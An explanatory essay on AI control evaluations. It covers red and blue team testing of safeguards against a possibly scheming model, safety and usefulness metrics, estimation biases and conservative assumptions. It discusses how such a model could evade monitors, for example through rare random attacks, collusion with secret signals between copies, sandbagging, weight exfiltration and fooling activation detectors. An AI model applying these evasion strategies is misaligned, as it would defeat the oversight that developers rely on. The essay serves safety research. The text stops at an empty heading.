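# AI control evaluations as a measure of progress toward control

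## What is a control evaluation?

AI control is an approach to AI safety that aims to prevent unacceptable outcomes even if an AI system deliberately tries to cause them. A control evaluation tests how well a set of safeguards does this. A group of people called the red team makes a model try to defeat the safeguards, and the evaluators estimate how often it would succeed. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, developed the method and in 2023 published what it believed was the first such test.

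In *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguished two defences against scheming, which is an AI's covert, strategic pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. Alignment means making sure that the model isn't scheming, while control means making sure that people stay safe even if it is, because it can't get past the safety measures. When a developer works on both, a scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if both fail.

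In episode 27 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Shlegeris described control as a way of managing "intentional risk", the risk that a model works to subvert its developers' attempts to ensure and evaluate safety. This excludes accidents and misuse by criminals. A company that worries about spies on its staff faces a similar problem. It can try never to hire one, which is hard to be sure of, or it can limit the damage that a few compromised employees could do. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think the second policy is easier and more reliable, and they want AI companies to treat their own models the same way. They hope this will work for the earliest systems that are useful enough to greatly speed up safety research, but they don't claim it will work for arbitrarily powerful AI.

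### The models, the safeguards and the teams

An evaluator first has to decide which models to suspect. An untrusted model is one that might be working against its developers, while a trusted model, usually a weaker one, is very unlikely to be. Shlegeris argued in *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* that the only reasonable conservative way to sort them, at the time, was to test how good each would be at deception, because a model too incompetent to think a deception through surely isn't carrying one out. Developers who sort models this way trust only their less capable ones.

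"Untrusted" describes a model's role in the test, and a model can be given that role even if nobody believes it is scheming. CeSIA's *Control Evaluations*, a chapter in the French AI safety centre's textbook, describes an early Redwood experiment on programming problems in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was the untrusted model and the older GPT-3.5 was the trusted one. Greenblatt and Shlegeris were confident that GPT-4 was not scheming.

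A control evaluation tests a control protocol, the set of safeguards and rules under which people use the untrusted model. In trusted monitoring, for example, a trusted model reviews the untrusted model's actions and refers suspicious ones for further checking. Resampling means drawing more than one candidate action from the untrusted model before choosing what to run or check. Real protocols combine several such measures with ordinary computer security and human review.

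In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) divide the testing of a protocol among three parties. A blue team describes the safeguards and argues that they would hold against an AI that tried to subvert them. A red team argues that they would not, and must propose at least one way the AI could cause an unacceptable outcome. A judge ensures that the contest is fair and thorough enough. Balesni and colleagues add that nobody had tested this procedure extensively in practice, and that it would probably need adapting.

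Evaluators can't let the red team cause a real catastrophe, and they have no perfect way to detect one. So the test uses a proxy bad outcome, a harmless event that stands in for the real one. For example, if the concern is that a model might copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a computer outside its developers' control, the evaluators can test whether it manages to move a meaningless file of the same size to another machine on a closed network. A good proxy is also easy to check, because the evaluators need to know for certain whether each attack succeeded, including attacks the protocol missed, and they often couldn't find this out in real use.

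### One evaluation from start to finish

Balesni and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an invented case, in which all the numbers are made up. An AI company wants to use an AI agent internally to prepare datasets that will be used to train other models for outside customers. The risk is that the agent secretly corrupts the data. When the evaluators simulate the work with no safeguards and instruct the agent to sabotage it, the agent succeeds about half the time.

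The blue team starts by specifying the protocol, which in this example is trusted monitoring. A weaker model scores each of the agent's outputs, people review the most suspicious ones, and the deployment is shut down if they confirm an attack. Everyone has to know exactly which safeguards are in force, because otherwise the final figure won't describe any particular system.

The red team then lists the safety properties that it expects the AI could violate anyway. It picks the most important ones, suggests how to test for a violation, and proposes an attack policy, which is the hostile behaviour it will give the model under test.

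Next the blue team may object, and the judge decides whether the violation would be serious enough to overturn the safety claim, whether the test is a good way to look for it, and whether the attack is fair. If the judge rejects the proposal, the red team has to propose another. At this stage someone also has to decide what will stand in for the catastrophe, where the test can safely run, and what to measure.

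These rulings can affect which weaknesses an evaluation finds. In another of Balesni and colleagues' examples, the blue team relies on a detector that reads the model's internal activity and stops the model when something looks wrong. The red team asks to train the model against the detector's inner workings. The blue team replies that its other safeguards would prevent the model from ever doing this, and the judge agrees and refuses the request. The red team later asks to see only the detector's verdict on each attempt. A deployed model could not learn from its mistakes in this way, but the judge allows the test as a reasonable safety margin. The red team quickly gets 1,000 different inputs past the detector, and the blue team has to add further layers of defence. If the judge had refused the second request too, the detector would have been deployed with its weakness undiscovered.

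Once the judge has approved a proposal, the red team prompts or trains the model to carry out the attack, and the evaluators count the results. Greenblatt and Shlegeris recommend that catching the AI in the act count as a success for the defenders, because they want to ensure that a scheming AI doesn't cause a catastrophe before its developers catch it. They argue that a clear case of sabotage would show the developers that they had a serious problem, making them far more likely to shut the system down until they had a credible solution.

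In the hypothetical example, the first protocol fails because the weaker monitor misses subtle sabotage. The blue team replaces it with a monitor built on the same model as the agent. The new monitor is better at detecting sabotage, but the judge has no more reason to trust it than to trust the agent, so the red team is allowed to control both, and the second protocol also fails. In the third protocol, the blue team adds detectors that read the agent's internal activity. The automated monitoring now misses 1% of attacks. Human reviewers see the other 99% and fail to recognise 0.5% of those, or 0.495% of all attacks, so 1.495% go undetected. The agent fails to carry out half of these, so about 0.75% of attacks succeed, which the judge finds acceptable.

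The 0.75% figure depends heavily on Balesni and colleagues' decision not to let their red team train against the new detectors. They argued that such training would make the contest unwinnable for the blue team and lead the evaluation to reject safe protocols. The figure therefore also relies on their assumption that a separate study had shown the detectors to be robust, although they acknowledged that no one had yet validated detectors like that.

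Even after a test is passed, the red team keeps making proposals until it has none left that the judge will accept, and it can make new ones after the system is in use. The judge may also lose patience with the blue team. In another example, the red team keeps finding new ways past a monitor, and the blue team keeps retraining the monitor to block the latest one. The judge concludes that this will go on forever and gives the blue team a month to find a defence that doesn't depend on having already seen the attack.

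Evaluators report a safety estimate for the most successful attack policy that the red team tried. An average over all the policies would be misleading, because a scheming model would have no reason to choose bad plans as often as good ones.

### The precedent in nuclear security

Redwood's researchers have compared this kind of test with security inspections at nuclear power plants, and the details match well. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes its "force-on-force" inspections in *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*. Specialists first work through attack scenarios on a mock-up of the plant. A mock adversary force then attacks the real site with simulated weapons and tries to reach and pretend to destroy enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core. This pretended destruction serves as a proxy bad outcome. A separate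 security force guards the plant against real intruders during the exercise.

According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, inspectors test a nuclear plant against a "design basis threat", a description of the adversary that the owners must be able to repel. The NRC revises this description from time to time. Passing is evidence that the plant can repel that adversary, but not necessarily others. An AI developer likewise has to specify the kind of attacker and the conditions of use its protocol is designed for.

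Lyman (2026) reports in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that by 1998 the mock attackers in these exercises had won at 27 of the 57 plants tested, even though the owners had strengthened their defences beforehand. He puts the recent failure rate at about five to ten percent of plants a year. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, but failure rates like these suggest that a security plan that looks sound on paper still needs to be tested against a live opponent.

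The inspections also show how much a test depends on who runs it. To avoid conflicts of interest, the NRC has required a clear separation between the mock attackers and the plant's own security force. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the commissioners' decision in April 2026 to change this arrangement. After the current three-year cycle, the NRC will instead observe an exercise that the plant operator conducts. Until then, operators will have a larger part in writing the scenarios, which the NRC can still review and approve, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). The NRC says this will maintain the goals of inspection at about half the cost. Lyman objects that self-run exercises give operators too many chances to make the test easier for the defenders.

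An AI company that employs the blue team, the red team and the judge is in the position of such an operator. Balesni and colleagues note that a red team delays a product when it finds flaws, so its members need strong reasons to look for them. They suggest basing part of red-teamers' pay on the flaws they find, and bringing in outsiders such as government institutes. Some outside testing of this kind already happens. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published early lessons from red-teaming the internal monitors of frontier AI companies.

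### How it differs from other safety tests

Most safety tests of AI systems measure either capabilities or propensities, the same two categories that *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses for safety assessments. Capability evaluations focus on what a system can and cannot do (*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, 2025). *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines propensities as a model's tendencies to show particular behaviours. Propensities need a different kind of measurement because more capability generally means more success at a task, while too much or too little of a tendency can be harmful. An alignment test is a difficult kind of propensity test because a scheming model would hide the tendency being measured.

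A control evaluation is closer to a capability test. Redwood Research treats it as a test for one dangerous capability, the ability to subvert a given set of safeguards well enough to cause an unacceptable outcome. An ordinary test for dangerous capabilities is then the special case with no safeguards. A developer doesn't need to test the safeguards until a model can do serious harm without them, at which point the developer has to show that the safeguards prevent that harm. In the invented example of the data-preparing agent, the capability test gave 50% and the control evaluation gave 0.75% for the same sabotage by the same agent.

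Balesni and colleagues break the risk from scheming into factors, and the three kinds of test bear on different ones:

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the AI can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(an unacceptable outcome follows, if it schemes)

They doubt that anyone can yet put well-calibrated numbers into this formula, and offer it as a way to organise the argument. Capability tests can show that the AI is unable to scheme, or that it could do little harm if it did. Alignment tests address the middle factor. A control evaluation assumes that the AI will scheme and estimates what would happen with the protocol in force.

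The middle factor is left alone because it is so hard to measure. Any good behaviour an evaluator observes might come from a scheming model trying to look aligned. In the invented case, the evaluators also put the agent through 1,000 tempting situations, and it behaved well in 99.9% of them. Balesni and colleagues count this only as supporting evidence, because a model can have many reasons for passing up a particular chance to misbehave. A control evaluation avoids part of this problem because the red team decides what the model should attempt, and the evaluators only have to find out whether it can succeed.

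A model might still sandbag a control evaluation by deliberately doing badly at the attacks it is told to carry out, which would make the safeguards look better than they are. Capability testing is difficult even without sabotage. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Greenblatt and Shlegeris accordingly claim only that control evaluations are about as tractable as testing security against human attackers, which is difficult but familiar work.

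People might use the results to answer two different questions. One is whether a system is under complete control, meaning that nothing the AI could do, under any condition of use, would lead to an unacceptable outcome. The other is whether control is improving, meaning that newer protocols control newer models better than the old protocols controlled the old models. A result can show a clear improvement without showing that control is complete. For example, cutting the success rate of an attack from 50% to 0.75% is a large improvement, but about one attack in 130 still succeeds, and that rate doesn't include attacks the red team didn't think of.

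## What do the safety and usefulness figures estimate?

A control evaluation can estimate each protocol's usefulness as well as its safety against the most successful attack policy. Usefulness is how much of the model's ordinary performance remains when the protocol is in use.

To interpret either score, readers need to know its estimand, the real-world quantity it is meant to estimate. For safety, developers want to know how likely they are to avoid a catastrophe if the model they deploy is scheming. But evaluators can only measure how often the protocol prevents a bad outcome chosen as a proxy for catastrophe, over a limited number of trials, against the attacks the red team thought of.

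### Safety

As a formula:

Safety(π) = min over a in A of Pr(no B | π, a)

π is the protocol, A is the list of attack policies that the red team tried, and a is any one of them. B is a proxy bad outcome that the AI brings about before anyone catches it. Pr(no B | π, a) is the probability that B doesn't occur when the model follows a under π. The minimum is the lowest of these probabilities across all the policies in A.

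Suppose a protocol scores 0.97, 0.92 and 0.99 against three attack policies. Its safety is the lowest score, 0.92. The average is 0.96, but the red team could raise it to 0.99 without any improvement to the protocol by adding ten attack policies that never work. The lowest score would still be 0.92.

A safety figure should also be defined for either one attempt or a whole deployment, because the two can differ greatly. In the invented case of the data-preparing agent, about 0.75% of attacks succeed, and the company shuts the agent down as soon as it catches one. A scheming agent therefore gets little more than one attempt, and even if it tried again after every unnoticed failure, its chance of ever succeeding would stay at about 0.75%. If the company instead only deleted each bad dataset and let the agent carry on, the agent would have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred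 independent attempts. The safety of the deployment would fall from over 0.99 to about 0.47, even though the monitors and reviewers were no worse at catching attacks.

### Usefulness

The formula for usefulness is a ratio:

Usefulness(π) = V(π) / V(no protocol)

V is the average score of a cooperative model, one that is trying to do its job, on a set of ordinary tasks. V(π) is that score with the protocol in place, and V(no protocol) is the same model's score without any safeguards. Usefulness is the ratio of V(π) to V(no protocol), so a usefulness of 0.85 means that the developer keeps 85% of the performance. The ratio could exceed 1 if human reviewers corrected the model's mistakes.

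The two scores thus come from separate runs, under opposite assumptions about whether the model is scheming. To find out what would happen if it were, the developer measures safety with a model that attacks. The developer also wants to know how much the safeguards reduce usefulness if the model is not scheming, so the usefulness runs use a cooperative model.

UK AISI and several partner organisations built ControlArena, a software library of ready-made test environments for AI control experiments. *Introducing ControlArena* explains that each environment comes with separate ways to score the legitimate work and the attacks. In one environment, an AI agent's main task is to update the configuration of cloud computers, and its side task is to weaken their security.

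Another protocol in the library shows where the loss of usefulness comes from. A monitor gives each of the untrusted model's outputs a suspicion score, and the protocol replaces outputs that score high with work from a trusted model, which is safe but of lower quality. Suppose the trusted model performs 55% as well as the untrusted one, and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest outputs. If the flagged outputs are typical, usefulness is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.55, or about 0.96. A stricter monitor that flags 40% of honest outputs would probably catch more attacks, but usefulness would drop to 0.82. If the monitor flags everything, the protocol uses only the trusted model's work, and usefulness is 0.55.

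A developer can always raise safety by letting the model do less. For example, a protocol that blocks every output has a safety of 1 and a usefulness of 0. Anyone who claims that control has improved therefore needs to report both scores. When Redwood Research summarised its first experiments, it claimed that its techniques had raised safety substantially above the baselines without substantially sacrificing performance. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It doesn't have to show that the system is worth using, and Balesni and colleagues leave usefulness out of their invented example of one, including false alarms and the agent's success at its intended work.

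### Why there is no single "percentage controlled"

Protocol P has a safety of 0.92. Suppose its usefulness is 0.85, and a second protocol, Q, is safer but less useful. The table compares both protocols with the simplest alternatives. All the numbers are made up.

| Option | Safety | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| No protocol | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Protocol P | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Protocol Q | 0.95 | 0.60 |
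| Trusted model alone | close to 1 | 0.55 |
| Block every output | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A third protocol that scored 0.90 for safety and 0.80 for usefulness would be worse than P, which scores higher on both. Choosing between P and Q requires a judgment about how much usefulness a point of safety is worth, because P is 25 percentage points more useful and Q is 3 points safer. P is better if a point of safety is worth less than about 8.3 points of usefulness, and Q is better if it is worth more.

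A single "percentage controlled" would have to assume how much usefulness a point of safety is worth. A plain average weights the two equally and gives P 88.5% and Q 77.5%. Weighting safety ten times as heavily as usefulness puts Q ahead, 91.8% to 91.4%. Neither ranking is wrong, but a reader who saw only the percentages couldn't tell that the choice of weights had decided the result.

A developer can choose the exchange rate openly by comparing expected losses. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the model is scheming. Choosing P over Q then raises the probability of a bad outcome by 0.2 × 0.03, or 0.006, but adds a quarter of the value of the model's work without safeguards. P is better unless the loss from the bad outcome would be more than about 42 times the value of the model's work without safeguards.

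The same calculation shows why the comparison should include the trusted model. If its safety is practically 1, it is a better choice than P once the harm from the bad outcome exceeds about 19 times the value of the model's work, a much lower threshold than the one at which Q overtakes P. Q is therefore never the best of the three by this calculation, even though it looks like a sensible compromise when compared only with P. Q could still be the best choice under a different rule. If a regulator required a safety of at least 0.94 and let the developer pick the most useful option that qualified, the developer would pick Q, which is slightly more useful than the trusted model.

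### How the safety figure enters the overall risk

No control evaluation could have supplied the 0.2 in that calculation. In the three-factor formula of Balesni and colleagues, it is the middle term, the probability that the AI will scheme if it can. With protocol P in force, and a model that is known to be able to scheme, the formula gives:

1 × 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.016

The control evaluation supplies only the 0.08, which is the chance of an unacceptable outcome if the model schemes, or 1 minus P's safety of 0.92. If new alignment research persuaded the developer to lower the middle factor to 0.1, the overall risk would halve to 0.008, although the protocol would be no better at stopping a scheming model. Switching to a protocol with a safety of 0.96 instead would also halve the risk. Developers who report a fall in overall risk therefore need to say which factor changed, so that readers can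 tell whether control improved.

Balesni and colleagues think such estimates would very likely be miscalibrated, meaning that outcomes people rated at 1.6% would happen more or less often than that. They add that a safety case doesn't need to end in a number. The middle factor is the least certain. If one expert puts it at 0.02 and another at 0.8, the overall risk in the example ranges from 0.0016 to 0.064, a fortyfold difference, even though both experts use the same control evaluation.

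Even the third factor is broader than what the evaluators measure. It covers everything that could go wrong over the model's whole lifecycle, including training and internal testing, whereas a control evaluation covers a particular protocol and a particular kind of harm. In their example, Balesni and colleagues split the risk into separate threats and test each one. They then argue that if none of the identified risks is unacceptable, the overall risk is acceptable too. This follows only if the limit for each threat is low enough to keep the combined risk acceptable. Ten threats with a 0.75% chance each could add up to as much as 7.5%. Shutting the agent down at the first detection would help if it tried the attacks one after another, but not if it launched them all at once. The red team can cover this possibility by including a combination of attacks in its list of policies.

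### When the minimum comes out too low

Evaluators estimate the probabilities in the safety formula from how often each attack failed in a limited number of trials, so chance makes each estimate slightly too high or too low. The attack with the lowest safety score is likely to be one that was both effective and lucky in its trials. The reported minimum therefore tends to be lower than the true minimum for the same list of attacks.

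For example, suppose a red team tries ten different attacks, the protocol's true safety against each is 0.95, and the evaluators run each attack 100 times. Each attack should succeed about five times, but the one that happens to succeed most often will succeed between eight and nine times on average. The evaluators will typically report a safety of about 0.91, although the true figure is 0.95 for every attack they tried.

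*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) proves that, in general, if each of several estimates is right on average, the highest is too high on average, unless the truly best option is certain to get the highest estimate. The same holds in reverse for the lowest. The error is largest when the options are closely matched, as in the example of the ten attacks. It almost disappears when one attack is far more successful than the rest, because luck rarely changes which one comes first.

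The same effect inflates top scores on AI benchmarks, where it is known as the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated it by repeatedly drawing smaller random sets of tasks from a benchmark, ranking the models on each set, and checking how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. Across 14 benchmarks, the top score was an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, the inflation was 0.9 points, and seven of the 13 increases in the record score in 2025 were smaller than that. The paper also found that scores near the bottom of a table tend to be too low, which is the error that affects a worst-case safety figure. These exact numbers can't be assumed to hold for control evaluations, where the number of attacks and trials will be different, but an error of a point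 or two would matter in a comparison between 0.92 and 0.95.

Held-out trials can correct this. The evaluators use one batch of trials to find the most successful attack, run that attack again in a fresh batch, and report only the fresh result. Any luck that helped the attack in the first batch is unlikely to be repeated. In the example of the ten equal attacks, the fresh result would average 0.95, the correct value.

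The correction can introduce its own error, because the first batch may single out the wrong attack. Suppose the evaluators of protocol P choose the attack with a safety of 0.97 one time in ten, by chance, and the 0.92 attack otherwise. Their fresh results will average 0.925, slightly above the true minimum. Van Hasselt proved that choosing on one sample and measuring on another never underestimates the minimum on average, and that the new error can be larger than the one it replaces. He illustrates the two errors with an earlier experiment on a classifier whose true error rate was 50%. Picking the best of several settings gave an estimate of 41.7%, and a method that separated choosing from measuring gave 54.2%. Statisticians have also shown that, in most cases of interest, no unbiased method exists.

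The direction of the error matters for a safety claim. The raw minimum errs toward understating safety, while the held-out result can slightly overstate it. Evaluators should publish both. They could also retest the two or three most successful attacks to reduce the chance of missing the worst one.

### When the minimum comes out too high

All of this applies only to the attacks on the red team's list, A. If the most effective attack isn't on the list, the reported safety is too high, and more trials won't reveal the mistake. Adding an attack to A can only lower the minimum safety or leave it unchanged, so the minimum over everything a scheming model could do is at most the minimum over what the red team tried.

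Suppose nobody thought of a fourth attack on protocol P, and P's safety against it is only 0.70. The evaluators could run ten thousand new trials of the three attacks they know about and get a very precise estimate of 0.92, but a scheming model that found the fourth attack would succeed 30% of the time. Q might also be a much better protocol than P if its safeguards happened to stop this attack.

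Held-out trials can correct a misleading score for an attack that the red team found, but they provide no evidence about attacks it didn't find. A method for evaluating tuned prompts has a similar limit. Developers often try many versions of a prompt on a benchmark and report the best score, much as a red team refines an attack on the same tasks until it works. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more honest way to report such results. Once the search is over, the method freezes a shortlist of candidates. It then splits a separate pool of test questions many times, using one part of each split to weight the candidates and the other to measure their performance. In experiments with 11 models, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default. But the statistical guarantees hold only for the frozen shortlist,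 and the method generates no new candidates.

In their safety case for the data-preparing agent, Balesni and colleagues include a separate premise that the evaluation missed no significantly better way for the agent to poison the data. The 0.75% figure can't support this premise, because the figure depends on it. Support would have to come from evidence about how good the red team is, and from expert judgement. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which concerns people who might use an AI assistant to do harm, the red team can't try anything illegal, so experts adjust the risk estimate to account for illegal strategies.

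The blue team can make the problem worse by fixing only what the red team finds. If developers train the safeguards against the listed attacks, the scores for those attacks and their minimum will rise, but the protocol may be no better against other attacks. To prevent this, the misuse safety case bars the developer from training on the red team's queries, except to patch specific vulnerabilities.

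The two biases can't be relied on to cancel out. Picking the luckiest attack makes the safety figure too cautious, but this error shrinks as evaluators run more trials. Xu and colleagues show that, among closely matched candidates, it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so quadrupling the tasks halves it. Leaving attacks untried makes the figure too optimistic, and more trials don't reduce that error. A larger evaluation of the same attacks is therefore more likely to produce a safety figure that is too optimistic.

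Nobody knows how large the remaining error is, but Greenblatt and Shlegeris of Redwood Research guessed in 2024 that if a control evaluation put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, the real chance would probably be more like 5% to 20%. They expected evaluators to have trouble finding good enough attacks and measuring the abilities of a model that might be sabotaging the test. If their guess is about right, a developer who believes there is a 20% chance of scheming should put the overall risk at 1% to 4%, whereas the evaluation alone would suggest at most 0.2%.

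## What follows from the conservative assumptions, and what does not?

Control evaluations can understate the risk from a scheming model even though evaluators assume a formidable opponent. In Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, Buck Shlegeris lists the assumptions behind his work. He calls them conservative because safeguards that work when the assumptions are true should also work when they are false.

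In general terms, the assumed AI has these traits:

- It works against the safeguards all the time.
- It plans very well and doesn't need to write down any of its reasoning, so nobody can read the plan.
- All its copies follow one coordinated strategy.
- It knows exactly which safeguards are in use.
- It knows a lot about the kinds of task it will meet.
- Its copies can settle on a shared signal without discussing it, and people won't notice the signal.
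- It can attack at random with exact odds, for example on one task in 10,000.

In a test, these traits determine what the red team may do. While preparing an attack policy, it may study the kinds of task the model will get, practise against the trusted monitor, and use game theory to work out how often to attack. But it may not see the particular tasks in the final test, so the model has to adapt the policy to them by itself.

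Shlegeris doesn't think most of the risk from misaligned AI comes from systems with every trait on the list. The first models that could cause a catastrophe may well be less competent and less consistent. The assumptions are still useful if they let evaluators draw conclusions about those models too.

### From stronger opponents to weaker ones

Suppose K is a class of possible opponents, s is its strongest member, and r is the real AI. With π for the protocol and B for the proxy bad outcome, as before:

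If r is in K, then Pr(B | π, r) ≤ Pr(B | π, s)

If the safeguards hold the strongest member to a success rate of 8%, no other member of the class will do better than 8%.

"Strongest" has to mean that s can do everything the other members can do, at least as well as they can. Extra knowledge meets this condition, because an AI that knows the safeguards can always behave like one that doesn't. Cryptographers use the same reasoning. They define some kinds of security by what an attacker may do, such as having messages of its choice encrypted. A more powerful attacker may also have encrypted messages decrypted. A cipher that withstands the more powerful attacker also withstands the less powerful one, because the more powerful attacker could leave its extra ability unused.

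Safeguards that fail against the strongest opponent might still hold against the real AI. A safety figure of 0.60 could therefore mean that the safeguards are poor, or that the assumed opponent is far better than anything the developer will deploy, and the evaluation alone isn't enough to determine which.

The inference also requires that the real AI be inside the class, and a red-team model that is better overall doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the red team's model is better at nine relevant skills, but the real AI is better at a tenth, persuading human reviewers, and the safeguards against persuasion are weak. The red team's model might then succeed 8% of the time under the protocol, and the real AI 30%. An AI can also leave the class after the test if its developers train it further or an employee starts helping it in a way the red team never tried.

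Shlegeris thinks scheming models could arrive in three stages. The earliest would lack some of the traits on the list, so the assumptions would be too pessimistic for them. Later models would have all the traits, and the assumptions would be about right. Eventually there would be far more powerful models that fall outside the class, and we could infer very little about them from results in the first two stages.

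Even when an evaluation assumes that the AI plans perfectly, its safety figure covers only the attacks that the red team tried, which may not include the best one. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which outlines a safety case for models that might manipulate people, therefore adds the premise that the red team's model is at least as competent at manipulation as the real AI. The paper suggests giving the red team information about the safeguards, or private information about whoever stands in for the target. Evaluators still need evidence that such measures are enough, and the conservative assumptions don't provide it.

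### The assumption evaluators don't make

Nothing on the list grants the AI unlimited skill in carrying out a plan. Evaluators measure that skill.

Shlegeris explains why using Redwood's original control experiments, in which the red team built a system that wrote sabotaged code. Some of the sabotage was subtle enough to get past every safeguard. The researchers estimated risk by measuring how often the system's code got through, rather than concluding that safety was zero because they had shown that the AI could produce a catastrophic output.

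Suppose the AI writes 1,000 sabotaged programs and 40 get past the safeguards, a success rate of 4%. An AI with unlimited skill would write only programs like those 40 and succeed every time. Nearly any protocol that lets an AI do useful work would have a safety of zero against such an opponent, because some harmful output would always get through. If nearly every protocol scored zero, the scores would not help anyone choose between protocols or tell whether control had improved.

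Shlegeris argues that a plan has to be optimistic about something, because otherwise no plan is possible. Many people who worry about AI risk would prefer developers not to build or deploy a very capable model at all if it might be dangerously misaligned. Shlegeris accepts that this is more conservative than control, but he prefers control because he thinks it's much more achievable in the political situation he expects.

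Any safety figure above zero therefore depends on a measurement of skill, which can be wrong in either direction. If the model hides its ability, or the red team trains it badly, the attacks will be too weak and the safety figure too high. If the training teaches the model skills it wouldn't otherwise have, the safety figure will be too low. Conservative assumptions about planning don't correct either error.

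### Reasons for assuming the worst

Shlegeris thinks a useful AI could plausibly satisfy each of the conservative assumptions. An AI could learn about its developer's safeguards from papers and news reports in its training data, or from background knowledge it needs for its job. It might also notice when another model's work replaces its own. Planning around the safeguards may not be very hard either. He thinks a very bright person who knows some mathematics and game theory could often find a near-optimal strategy in less than an hour. Training against scheming might also remove the incompetent schemers and leave the more competent ones. He is much less sure that models will be good at agreeing on secret signals, because ordinary training doesn't obviously teach this.

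Measuring these traits would be better than assuming them, but it is difficult. To find out how good a possibly scheming model is at something, evaluators can train it on many examples and then test it on new ones. The training makes it harder for the model to hide an ability, and the new examples show whether it has a general skill or has only memorised a few patterns.

This method fails for most of the traits on the list. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model can attack on exactly one task in 10,000. If they train it to do so, they will probably succeed, because a neural network can easily represent such a rule, but they still won't know whether the model could have done it without the training. Secret signals raise the same problem. Strategy raises a different one, because beating a protocol might take only a few insights. Once evaluators have taught the model those insights,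 they may have none left to test whether it can find new ones. Carrying out a given plan is easier to measure because evaluators can usually set many different tasks.

The assumptions also make a safety argument harder to manipulate. If developers could argue that their AI lacked some of the traits, they would have many chances to reach a convenient answer, whether on purpose or by accident. Suppose a developer runs ten weak experiments, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly suggesting that the AI lacks a trait it would need to beat the safeguards. There is a 65% chance that at least one will be wrong in this way, and the developer could build its case on that one. Requiring developers to assume every trait would remove this opportunity. Shlegeris also hoped that such a rule would let regulators specify a procedure in advance instead of judging a pile of hard-to-interpret evidence.

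### Kerckhoffs's principle

The assumption that the AI knows the safeguards has a long-standing counterpart in cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains its design, as long as the key stays secret. The American mathematician Claude Shannon made the same assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He called it "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because he expected the enemy to find out about any system eventually. He compared it to the assumption in game theory that an opponent discovers one's strategy.

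The nearest thing a control protocol has to a cryptographic key is whatever the AI can't predict even when it knows the whole protocol, such as which actions a random check will select. A red team may know that reviewers look at 5% of actions, but if it also knew which 5%, it could attack only on the other 95%, and the test would be pointless.

Shlegeris acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. He cites the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, who had heard that American security officials used to assume that the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin. AI developers may have much more control over what their models find out. Balesni and colleagues advise developers to keep the details of their safeguards secret and to prevent copies of the AI from sharing what they learn about the safeguards.

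Developers can test the protocol against a red team that knows everything about it and still keep the details from the deployed AI as an extra precaution. The evaluation then remains valid even if the AI learns those details. If developers instead test against an uninformed red team, the safety figure is valid only while the AI doesn't know the details, and they may have no way of telling when it learns them.

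### What the assumptions cost

Conservative evaluations can undervalue safeguards that work only against less capable opponents. In untrusted monitoring, for example, a copy of the suspect model reviews the model's work. If an evaluation assumes that the copies coordinate perfectly, the reviewer lets every attack through and the safeguard appears useless. But Shlegeris thinks untrusted monitoring is easy to use and probably works very well if the copies are unable or unwilling to collude.

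As a made-up example, suppose that attacks succeed 50% of the time with no safeguards, and that a weak trusted monitor reduces this to 30%. An untrusted monitor reduces it to 5% if the copies don't collude, and leaves it at 50% if they do. A conservative evaluation would give the trusted monitor a safety of 0.70 and the untrusted monitor 0.50. But a developer who thinks there is a 30% chance of collusion should expect 18.5% of attacks to succeed with the untrusted monitor (0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 5%), well below the 30% with the trusted monitor. The trusted monitor is the better choice only if the chance of collusion is above about 56%.

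A conservative score is at best a lower limit on a protocol's safety, and the protocol with the higher limit isn't always the safer one. The scores rank protocols against the assumed opponent, and the order may be different against the AI the developer actually has.

Shlegeris names two other kinds of safeguard that have the same problem: detectors that read the model's internal activity, and searches before deployment for situations in which the model misbehaves. He advises spending most of the effort on conservative evaluations, then using judgement to give safeguards like these some extra weight. This brings back some of the discretion that the assumptions were meant to remove, but the alternative is to neglect measures that take little effort and may well work.

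The assumptions may also include optimal play that no model could manage. In one project that Shlegeris describes, the AI had to choose how often to attack. The researchers could find the best rate only with a complicated numerical method and powerful graphics processors, and he thinks it is basically absurd to suppose that an AI could solve the problem in its head. They still assumed that it would play optimally, because they had to assume some strategy and he knew of no other choice nearly as principled or as hard to game by accident.

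A red team can also be unrealistically good at carrying out attacks. If it is allowed to search for inputs that reliably defeat a monitor and then train the model to use them, the attack policy may become much more capable than we should expect the real AI to be. Shlegeris lists this as one of the problems that conservative assumptions don't solve.

### Shlegeris's revisions

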